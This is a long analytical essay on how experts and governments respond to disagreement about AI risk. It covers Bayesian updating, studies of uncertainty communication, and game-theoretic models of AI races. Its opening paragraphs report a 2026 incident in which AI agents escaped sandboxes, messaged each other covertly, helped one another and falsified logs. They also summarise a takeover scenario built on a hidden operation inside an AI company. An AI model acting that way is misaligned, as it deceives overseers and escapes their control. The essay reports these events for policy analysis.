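Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives the clearest account of a changed mind. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she lists five things she had been very wrong about. She had expected a few separate escapes by agents trying to steal answers. She had not expected so many agents or so much illicit messaging, and she was wrong about the agents' goals. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they put so much effort into falsifying logs.

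Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she has in mind, agents would first run a hidden operation inside an AI company, then bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's work. She thinks agents will probably be able to run such an operation within six months. But she already expected extremely rapid progress before the incident, so her essay shows that an expert who was already worried became more so. One reader replied that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator could all help an agent complete a task, and that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description.

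Amodei changed his mind mainly about policy. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He was already worried about AI before July. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, published before the incidents, quotes Amodei's warning in January of an attack that could cause millions of casualties. It also reports warnings from Bengio and Hinton, so their alarm after July is not evidence that they changed their minds.

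Kapoor and Narayanan moved furthest among the sceptics. Their concessions in September were about capability (AI's progress at hacking) and deployment (companies' lack of precautions). LeCun and Khlaaf also think the companies were careless, so the two sides are now fairly close on that point. They remain much further apart on whether capable systems will tend to act against human intentions. That question accounted for the largest part of the gap in the earlier example of two experts and three cruxes.

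### How one event can move two people apart

Two people can agree on how strongly an event supports a claim and still end up further apart after it. Suppose a sceptic gives the danger a 2% chance of being real and a worried expert gives it 30%. Both think an event like the break-in had a 60% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. After the break-in, the sceptic should move to about 6% and the worried expert to about 56%, which widens the gap between them from 28 percentage points to about 50.

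The sceptic's view can be represented as 1,000 possible worlds. The danger is real in 20 of them, and the event happens in 12 of those. The danger is not real in the other 980, but the event still happens in 196 of them. Once the event has happened, only 208 worlds remain possible, and the danger is real in 12 of them, or about 6%. For the worried expert, the same calculation leaves 320 worlds, and the danger is real in 180 of them, or about 56%.

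This is Bayes' theorem, which is easier to use with odds:

odds after the event = odds before × (chance of the event if the danger is real ÷ chance if it is not)

The term in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 3 here. The sceptic's odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, and the worried expert's from 30:70 to 90:70. Each further event of the same kind would triple the odds again.

| Events so far | Sceptic | Worried expert | Gap in points | Ratio |
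| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 30.0% | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 5.8% | 56.3% | 50.5 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 79.4% | 63.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 35.5% | 92.0% | 56.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 62.3% | 97.2% | 34.9 | 1.6 |

After one event, the ratio between the two estimates has shrunk, but the gap in percentage points has nearly doubled. The gap peaks after the second event and is still wider after the fourth than it was at the start. A journalist who compared the percentages would report growing polarisation, although both experts had moved in the same direction for the same reason.

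The first event also changes neither expert's advice. In Katzke and Futerman's example, where waiting carries a 20% risk, the worried expert favours holding back from the start, and the sceptic favours it only after the third event. The table assumes that the events are independent. The OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures were not, because they involved similar technology in similar tests, so anyone who counted them as two separate events would change their estimate too much.

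A sceptic who agrees with LeCun would use a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would think agents told to hack are equally likely to escape a leaky sandbox whether or not future AI is controllable. Their estimate stays at 2%. The worried expert's still rises to 56%, so the gap grows to 54 points and the higher estimate is now 28 times the lower. Neither has made an arithmetic error, and more incidents of the same kind would not bring them together. A break-out from a well-built sandbox might, if the agents had their usual safeguards and a task they could complete honestly, because it would be much harder to blame on the test.

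The example also treats the danger as something people can discover but not change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. An incident that frightens companies into taking better precautions could lower the risk while strengthening the case that it was real. An expert who learned a lot from the summer of 2026 might therefore give the same probability as before.

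## Experiments on what reported disagreement does to readers and negotiators

Ministers learn about the scientists' disagreement through reports and briefings, and two accurate accounts of it can leave very different impressions. Psychologists and communication researchers study this by giving people the same scientific claim in different wordings and comparing their answers. Most participants have been members of the public reading about climate, health or official statistics. The few experiments with officials and other professionals are a better guide to how a ministry would read a joint report.

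### Ranges, missing evidence and disagreement

A panel unsure how likely people are to lose control of AI could give a range, say there is too little research for an estimate, or report that experts disagree. All three statements might be honest, but readers respond to them differently.

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They called an effect negative if uncertainty made people believe a message less, trust it less or become less willing to follow its advice. Reports of disagreement produced most of the negative effects, in 17 of the roughly 30 publications that tested them. Gustafson and Rice write that such reports never had a positive effect and that numerical ranges never had a negative one. The pattern is fairly clear, but "never" is a little too strong, because their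 table has an apparent exception to each claim. A dispute about electromagnetic fields improved people's view of the state of the science, and a range made one source seem less expert, though more trustworthy.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles to estimate the size of these effects.

| What readers learn | Gustafson and Rice | Guo and colleagues, attitudes | Guo and colleagues, credibility |
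| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The figure lies within a range | Positive or no effect | −0.15 | No clear effect |
| Evidence is missing | Mixed | No clear effect | +0.09 |
| Experts disagree | Negative or no effect | −0.12 | No clear effect |

The effects are in standard deviations, and all are small. An effect of −0.12 means that the average reader who hears about a disagreement is about as favourable as someone at the 45th percentile of those who don't. The two reviews disagree about ranges, but the −0.15 estimate comes from only three studies.

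The effect of reported disagreement also depends on the topic. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared several kinds of uncertainty in a test on 2,247 Americans. Reported disagreement somewhat weakened messages about climate change but not messages about food labels or dangerous machinery.

The effect of reported disagreement on people's fears also depends on which claim is disputed. In several experiments, reports of a dispute over whether vaccines are safe made readers more doubtful that they are. In a briefing on AI, a paragraph about dissenting experts will probably weaken whichever claim the briefing opens with, whether that is a warning or a company's assurance that its systems are under control. An official who drafts a briefing can therefore influence its effect by changing the order of the sentences, without leaving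 anything out.

### Vague words and trust

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In one text, some participants read only that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

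Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The vague statement, but not the range, also slightly reduced trust in the people who produced the number. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a similar result from more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Van der Bles and colleagues also added a range to the unemployment rate in a live article on the BBC News website. The 1,531 readers who answered their questions found the figure less certain with the range, but no less trustworthy.

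The joint reports that mention the dispute over loss of control put no numbers on it, although these results suggest that a numerical range might do less harm to trust. A range might not convey much, however. In one of the experiments, doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide, and few ministers would have much more context for judging one for the probability of losing control of AI.

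Statisticians can also measure unemployment, whereas the chance of losing control of AI is a forecast about something that has never happened. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. But the fear that communicating uncertainty generally reduces trust looks exaggerated. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven of those studies were free of major methodological problems, but they also showed no overall effect.

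### Small minorities of dissenters

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes scientists nearly all agree unless told otherwise, so evidence of a strong majority does not raise support unless the sceptics are almost silent.

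Gustafson and Rice report that greater agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists and lowered it among those who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion to them.

If officials thought about AI in this way, a report that left out the dispute would win the most support for restraint. That support would be fragile, because a minister could change their mind after meeting one eminent sceptic. False confidence can also damage trust when the evidence changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a health authority's statement that a vaccine had no link with heart inflammation, and then evidence that overturned it. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. This matters for reports on AI because the science changes quickly.

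The assumption of near-unanimity is also much less plausible for AI than for the environment. LeCun and Hinton have argued in public for years, and an official who has heard both learns little from a report that experts disagree.

### Messages about consensus

Climate researchers have tried the opposite approach of telling people how much scientists agree. They rely on the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed. In this model, learning that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate raises someone's estimate of scientific agreement. The higher estimate makes them more convinced that the problem is real and more worried about it, and both increase their support for public action.

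Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimate of that agreement more than it changes their own beliefs. Across 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, a single message about the scientific consensus raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but people's own belief in the facts by only 0.12. Večkalov and colleagues tested the climate message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). It corrected many people's idea of what scientists think (0.47) and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change (at most 0.10), but it did not directly increase their support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

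Landrum and Slater write in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* that researchers disagree, "sometimes vociferously", about how to study messages about scientific consensus. One difficulty is that people who dislike climate policy may say that scientists are divided in order to justify their opinion, in which case correcting them about the scientists would not change what they want. In an experiment with 1,329 Americans, the politicisation of climate science weakened the consensus message for nearly every kind of Republican and Democratic supporter.

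Nobody could honestly send such a message about the probability of losing control of AI, but scientists could send one about the need for more safety research, which most respondents to the AI Impacts survey supported. The climate results suggest that it would improve officials' knowledge of what scientists think but do little else. They are also mildly reassuring about the lack of consensus on AI, because if near-unanimity among climate scientists adds so little support for action, the lack of it among AI experts may not reduce support much. However, Aklin and Urpelainen's results suggest that dissent lowers support more than agreement raises it.

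### Negotiators in Paris

The most useful evidence about officials comes from *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues. They interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. About half were negotiators, including eight who led their delegations.

Each policymaker first gave the probability that by 2100 the world would have warmed by less than 2°C, by 2–3°C, by 3–4°C or by more than 4°C, assuming that countries kept their pledges. The interviewer then described one path that emissions might follow and showed the forecasts of 30 climate models for that path. A third of the policymakers saw a box covering the middle 90% of the forecasts, with a line at the average. Another third saw the same box and a dot for each model outside it, and the rest saw a dot for every model. All the policymakers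 then gave their four probabilities again.

Only 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change their answers. On average, the policymakers' second answers remained closer to their original views than to the forecasts. Bosetti and colleagues later repeated the main parts of the experiment with European business students, who started from similar views but moved further towards the forecasts.

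Negotiators moved less than the other policymakers in Paris, perhaps because they were reluctant, consciously or not, to depart from their country's position. Nationality seems to have mattered too. In a supplementary analysis, Bosetti and colleagues found that policymakers from vulnerable countries, emerging economies and the largest emitters, a group that includes the United States and China, ended further from the forecasts than non-negotiators from other developed countries.

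Some of this caution may have been reasonable. In the published article, Bosetti and colleagues accepted that people aware of controversies over the forecasts could reasonably give more weight to their own views. They also dropped a phrase from their preprint, which had called adopting the forecast "the rational thing to do" for anyone without special knowledge of the models. Some respondents may also have doubted the emissions path, although the interviewers asked them to take it as given.

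Bosetti and colleagues' results on format are more encouraging for reporting disagreement openly. Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move towards the forecasts than those who saw only the box, and they found the information just as credible. Seeing how much the models differed did not put them off, perhaps because they could also see where most of the dots clustered. But the advantage was modest. It did not appear for warming above 4°C or among the students, and it was not statistically significant on the other measures of how far people had moved.

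A report on AI could copy this format by plotting each expert's estimate of the chance of losing control. But the dots in Paris came from models that other scientists could inspect, and all 30 models predicted warming. AI experts' estimates would run from nearly zero to nearly certain, and nobody could check how each expert reached a number. Every policymaker in Paris saw at least a range, so the experiment does not show whether a single agreed figure would have persuaded them more.

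The policymakers also had trouble with probabilities. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, although the four ranges covered every possible outcome. They marked each probability on a separate scale, which may partly explain the errors. Even so, a difference of a few percentage points between two expert estimates may mean little to officials.

Rivals' starting views could matter a great deal. Suppose one government puts the chance of losing control of its own AI at 2% and another puts it at 30%. Both read a report whose average estimate is 16%, and each gives that estimate a third of the weight and its own view two-thirds. The first moves to about 7% and the second to about 25%. Their estimates are now closer, but in Katzke and Futerman's example, where waiting carries a 20% risk, the first government still builds and the second still holds back.

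### Conflicting advisers

A minister's two advisers might agree that the chance of a disaster is between 10% and 30%, or one might say 10% and the other 30%. The midpoint is 20% in both cases, but in the second the minister faces disagreement between the advisers as well as uncertainty about the risk.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires when experts agreed on one figure, shared a range, or conflicted. The insurers charged more under both kinds of uncertainty than when the experts agreed on one figure. They tended to charge most for floods and hurricanes when the experts conflicted, but for house fires they tended to charge more when the experts shared a range. Both kinds of uncertainty therefore made the insurers more cautious, and the kind mattered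 less than whether there was any uncertainty at all. Aklin and Urpelainen's respondents, by contrast, supported less action against the danger when experts conflicted.

The insurers' reaction is an example of ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in unknown proportions. Berger and Bosetti found that policymakers at the Paris conference were also generally ambiguity averse, and that country of origin made no difference. A shared dislike of unknown odds might seem to favor restraint.

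Ambiguity aversion favours restraint only if a government finds the technology harder to predict than it finds its rival. An insurer can always protect itself by charging more, but a state faces one unknown danger if it builds advanced AI and another if it waits while its rival builds. Suppose experts put the danger of building anywhere from 1% to 30% and the danger of waiting anywhere from 15% to 25%. A government would build if it compared the midpoints, 15.5% and 20%, but wait if it compared the worst cases, 30% and 25%. If it understood its rival so poorly that the danger of waiting ran from 5% to 35%, it would build by either method.

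Conflicting information may also matter more when people can compare it with an alternative. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* found that people treated conflicting and merely ambiguous information alike when they faced only one of them, but most people strongly avoided the conflicting information when they had to choose between the two. A minister who receives only a joint report may therefore read its account of a dispute as ordinary uncertainty, while one who also receives a confident memo from a single adviser may prefer the memo. Other experiments similarly found that people who combine several opinions tend to give extra weight to those expressed with certainty.

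Officials may also learn more readily from good news. *How Do Policymakers Update* describes experiments in which officials showed "asymmetric optimism", responding more to results that were better than they expected than to worse ones. They also often ignored how precise a result was. Senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from officials like those tested. The experiments were about the benefits of aid and other public programmes, but if the same habits apply to AI, a minister briefed on a split between optimists and pessimists will hear a more optimistic account than the experts gave.

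### Security officials with a rival

The finding most likely to hold for security officials is that people give more weight to their existing views than to a new report. It was strongest among the negotiators, the participants most like diplomats and defence officials, and a security ministry has at least as many reasons to defend an established position. The average effects on the public's attitudes are much less useful, because a difference of 0.12 standard deviations across thousands of readers is almost no help in predicting how one minister will react, especially one with expert staff and secret intelligence.

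Security officials may also handle vague language better than the public. According to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, military and intelligence analysts use the Admiralty Code, a set of labels for the quality of information. People who grade sources for a living might not be put off by a statement that evidence is weak. But analysts learn to grade reports of past events, and that skill may not carry over to the joint reports, which are mainly about something that has not happened.

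The subject also matters. At the Harvard talk, the audience's average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and a self-selected audience is a poor guide to how a ministry would respond.

The biggest difference between these experiments and the problem of restraint is that the experiments involved no rival. A policymaker in Paris could accept the models' forecasts without giving another country any advantage. A security official who accepts a high estimate of the danger from AI may have to recommend giving up a lead, and so has a motive to side with the sceptics. That official may also distrust a joint report because the rival's scientists helped to write it.

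The experiments also measure only what readers believe themselves, not what they think a rival who has read the same report believes.

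## How much agreement restraint needs, in models and laboratory games

Unlike those experiments, game theory includes a rival, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Even a very simple game shows fairly precisely how dangerous a state must think advanced AI is before it will hold back, and how much scientists can disagree before restraint fails.

### Two states and a threshold

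Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Five quantities determine what happens to them.

- *p* is the probability of a shared disaster if only one state races.
- *r* is the probability of a shared disaster if both race. It is higher than *p*, because competition leaves less time for safety.
- *G* is the gain to a state that races alone and keeps control of what it builds.
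- *D* is the loss to a state that holds back while its rival succeeds.
- *L* is the loss to each state in a shared disaster.

If both hold back, each gets 0, and A's other payoffs are measured from there.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*D* − *pL* |
| A races | (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* | −*rL* |

If A is sure that B will hold back, it compares 0 with (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. It prefers to hold back when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p*(*G* + *L*) being greater than *G*. The restraint threshold, the probability of disaster above which a state prefers to hold back provided its rival does too, is therefore

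*p*\* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If winning is worth 1 and the disaster is worth −19, *p*\* is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Nobody has measured these values. I chose −19 because it puts the threshold at the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. A state that accepts the median is indifferent between racing alone and mutual restraint. A state that accepts the survey's mean, 16.2%, expects to lose 2.24 by racing alone, so it prefers mutual restraint.

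### Confidence in the rival

A state above the threshold may still race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Suppose A believes B will hold back with probability *q*. If B holds back, A is worse off racing than holding back, by *pL* − (1 − *p*)*G*. If B races, A is worse off holding back than racing, by (1 − *p*)*D* − (*r* − *p*)*L*. A should hold back when *q* times the first amount is at least (1 − *q*) times the second.

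Suppose *D* is 4, which makes defeat bad but much less bad than disaster, and a second racer adds 5 percentage points to the danger. At *p* = 10%, the two amounts are 1.00 and 2.65, so A must be at least 2.65 ÷ 3.65, or about 73%, sure that B will hold back.

| A's estimate of *p* | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race | How sure A must be of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | +0.60 | −4.30 | −1.33 | Races whatever B does |
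| 5% | 0 | −4.75 | −1.90 | 100% |
| 10% | −1.00 | −5.50 | −2.85 | 73% |
| 16.2% | −2.24 | −6.43 | −4.03 | 52% |
| 30% | −5.00 | −8.50 | −6.65 | 27% |

Fear of the technology can partly make up for distrust of the rival. A state that puts the danger at 30% will hold back even if it thinks B will probably race, and above about 76% it will hold back whatever B does. At 2%, it will race whatever assurance B gives. Two states that both put the danger at 2% are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back (0 each) than if both raced (−1.33 each). Shared fear alone will not get them out of it, but an inspected and enforced treaty might.

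Katzke and Futerman's example, with a 10% risk from building and 20% from waiting, is a special case of this model in which *G* is 0, *D* equals *L* and a second racer adds no danger. In that case, a state should hold back whenever the chance that its rival will build is below *p*.

### When disagreement does harm

If the stakes are the same for both states, the lower of their two estimates determines whether restraint is possible. Suppose one government puts the danger at 2% and the other at 60%. Their average is 31%, far above the threshold, but the first government races. The second knows this and races too, because 60% is below the 76% at which it would hold back alone. Two governments that both put the danger at 8% have a much lower average, yet they can restrain each other if each is at least 82% sure the other will hold back.

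Scientists can therefore disagree widely without undermining restraint, as long as every estimate a government might believe is above *p*\*. Expert estimates ranging from 6% to 90% would all support mutual restraint, while estimates of 1% to 4% would all support racing, despite being much closer together.

Real estimates fall on both sides of 5%. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) repeats a list from Wikipedia that runs from 0% for LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky. Lowering the threshold would put some sceptics' estimates above it, but not all. Ng's estimate of one in ten million would reach *p*\* only if the disaster were about ten million times as bad as winning is good.

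A government that weighs both camps can still end up above the threshold. The two experts in the earlier table of cruxes gave overall estimates of 27% and 0.25%. A government that gave the worried expert only an 18% chance of being right would reach a weighted average of about 5%, and a 36% chance would raise it to about 10%. Disagreement weakens restraint much more if officials choose the expert whose conclusion they like, because a single eminent sceptic can then bring the government's estimate down to nearly zero.

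Disagreement can also lead to a race when both governments privately put the danger above the threshold. Suppose A and B both put it at 10%, but each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other has accepted a sceptic's estimate and will race. Each can then be at most 67% sure that the other will hold back, but needs to be 73% sure to hold back itself, so both race. If both put the danger at 16.2%, each would need to be only 52% sure, and both would hold back.

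### When the stakes change

The stakes are at least as uncertain as the danger. In this table, *p* is 10% and a second racer still adds 5 points.

| Stakes | *G* | *D* | *L* | *p*\* | How sure a state must be of its rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original values | 1 | 4 | 19 | 5% | 73% |
| Winning is worth more | 5 | 4 | 19 | 21% | Races whatever its rival does |
| Disaster is less bad | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10% | 100% |
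| Disaster is much worse | 1 | 4 | 99 | 1% | Holds back whatever its rival does |
| Defeat is as bad as disaster | 1 | 19 | 19 | 5% | 94% |
| The winner shares the prize | 0.5 | 2 | 19 | 2.6% | 37% |

A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, derives the same kind of threshold. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster makes mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because a state that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has built a controlled superintelligence. The threshold would be 50% only if disaster were exactly as bad as winning is good.

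The post is right that the fear of defeat does not change the threshold, since *D* does not appear in the formula for *p*\*. But Ash's worry remains, because when defeat is as bad as disaster, a state at 10% has to be 94% sure of its rival, and few governments are that sure of an adversary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a race model that treats defeat and disaster as equally bad, but concedes that this is probably unrealistic because states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI.

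People can also disagree about the value of winning. One reader of the LessWrong post noted that an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a leader could set *G* high enough to race at almost any risk.

Experts disagree about the stakes as well as the probability. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first state with superintelligence to overpower all the others, from an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect that state to lose control of it. Both groups think superintelligence would be enormously powerful, so they agree that *D* is large and differ mainly over *p*. Adherents of a third view, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much human work without overturning geopolitics. A government that believed them would see little danger,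 but it would also have less to fear from coming second. The adviser who most threatens restraint is therefore one who thinks superintelligence would be both decisive and easy to control.

The model is heavily simplified. It gives both states the same payoff if they race, although one of them would probably win. If each has an even chance of winning when no disaster occurs, the confidence a state needs when it puts the danger at 10% falls from 73% to 58%, because racing now carries a risk of defeat too. The model also assumes that A's and B's projects are equally dangerous. Officials may well trust their own engineers more than foreign ones, and a government that put the danger of its own project at 3% and its rival's at 20% would race.

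The model also doesn't allow for inspections, partial slowdowns, or sabotage as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It treats *G* and *p* as independent, but they may rise together. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the rapid progress that would make a lead decisive would also make control harder to keep.

### What the published models add

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams can each gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner avoids disaster, a losing team gets a payoff of 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so a team with an enmity of 1 regards defeat as no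 better than disaster.

In their formulas, greater hostility between teams can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. At an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance is zero. With five teams at an enmity of 1, the chance is 80%.

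Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their capabilities, because teams that know they are weak or nearly level have more reason to cut corners. This complicates the recommendation in *The Closing Window* that rivals exchange details of unreleased systems. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but harder when they learn they are close. Both models are about information on capabilities, so an exchange about how dangerous each side thinks the technology is could have quite different effects.

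*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking in most important tasks, arrives whichever pace they choose, and exactly one country gets it first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. Suppose accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. Accelerating then raises the country's expected payoff by 3, before subtracting the shared harm. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that harm is below 3, and in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is stable once they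 reach it, if it is above 3.

Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large the shared harm. If B has already accelerated, A suffers that harm whatever it does, so slowing down only reduces A's chance of coming first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory on this point. It models a race already under way, in which each side decides when to deploy. Because the catastrophe would hit both sides equally, its harm cancels out when each side compares deploying with waiting. The result is the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute's essay described, in which both sides deploy even though each expects to lose by it. In Tan's model, the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and smaller disasters do not deter anyone.

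If Tan is right, even complete agreement among scientists would come too late once the race had begun. But the risk of disaster is irrelevant to A's choice only if A's racing adds nothing to it. In the two-state model above, a second racer adds 5 points. With *p* at 10%, a state that thought disaster more than 72 times as bad as winning is good would therefore stop even if certain that its rival would continue. Whether a state stops depends a good deal on how much more dangerous two reckless projects are than one. Scientists could study that question without first settling how dangerous one is.

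Tan proposes two remedies. The first would make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the cost of ruin, since two players would suffer it. That might work for companies, but no court could collect from rival states. The second would guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which looks more useful between states because it reduces both the reward for winning and the fear of losing. In the last row of the stakes table, halving both cuts the confidence a state needs from 73% to 37%.

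Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask how bad a catastrophe must be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. They set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers. Their formulas imply that two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race will each pause alongside the other once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each will pause even while the other races once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

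At the same 15% risk, the simple model above gives 5.7, compared with 1.6 in Roussel and colleagues' model. The main reason is that a state that pauses in their model can still win safely later, so it gives up much less. A temporary pause should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent ban.

A lead makes the state ahead much more willing to pause than the state behind. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, the formulas imply that it will pause whenever its rival does, but the rival will join it only if catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives a more reassuring result for moderately hostile rivals, where the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

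Roussel and colleagues also find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier. When they double their measure of technological uncertainty, the two thresholds for level rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. LeCun's doubts about today's methods might therefore help restraint, since states have less reason to rush to build something that may not be possible. But the paper's formulas support this less clearly than its description does, because the doubled measure controls how far luck outweighs a lead. A state could be certain that superintelligence is possible and still have no idea who will get there first.

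None of these models includes two states that disagree about the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, every team knows exactly how much risk it takes. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same perceptions and acknowledge leaving out differing ones, while Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be to future work. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) treats the American–Chinese race as a series of interactions, which is more realistic than a single choice because each side can react to the other. Abraham and colleagues also analyse repeated choices, and find that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime.

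### Laboratory games about tipping points

Economists have tested how people handle a similar problem, with climate change as the disaster. If countries emit too much, the climate may cross a tipping point that harms all of them. The countries may not know where that point lies (threshold uncertainty) or how much damage crossing it would do (impact uncertainty).

Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, showed in theory that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know where the threshold is and have enough to gain by avoiding it. In the journal version, Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces" such an agreement. In the theory, uncertainty about the impact of crossing the threshold does not change this, but uncertainty about where the threshold is usually makes cooperation collapse.

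*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which fear of a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when the impact of crossing it was uncertain. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty about the threshold people could tolerate. In that experiment, 500 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

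When the threshold was known to be 150, a group could reach it if every player contributed 15 chips, which left each with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody contributed. In the other versions, the threshold could be anywhere in a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after the players had contributed.

| Where the threshold lay | Width of range | Result in ten groups | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
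| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 0 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Theory had predicted where cooperation would break down. If everyone else contributes enough to make the group completely safe, a player who keeps back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have paid, a net saving of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, at an expected cost of €1.50, so the player contributes. If it is 20 wide, the expected cost is only €0.75, and the player keeps the chip. The choice switches at a width of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Making the forecast slightly vaguer turned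 fairly reliable cooperation into certain failure.

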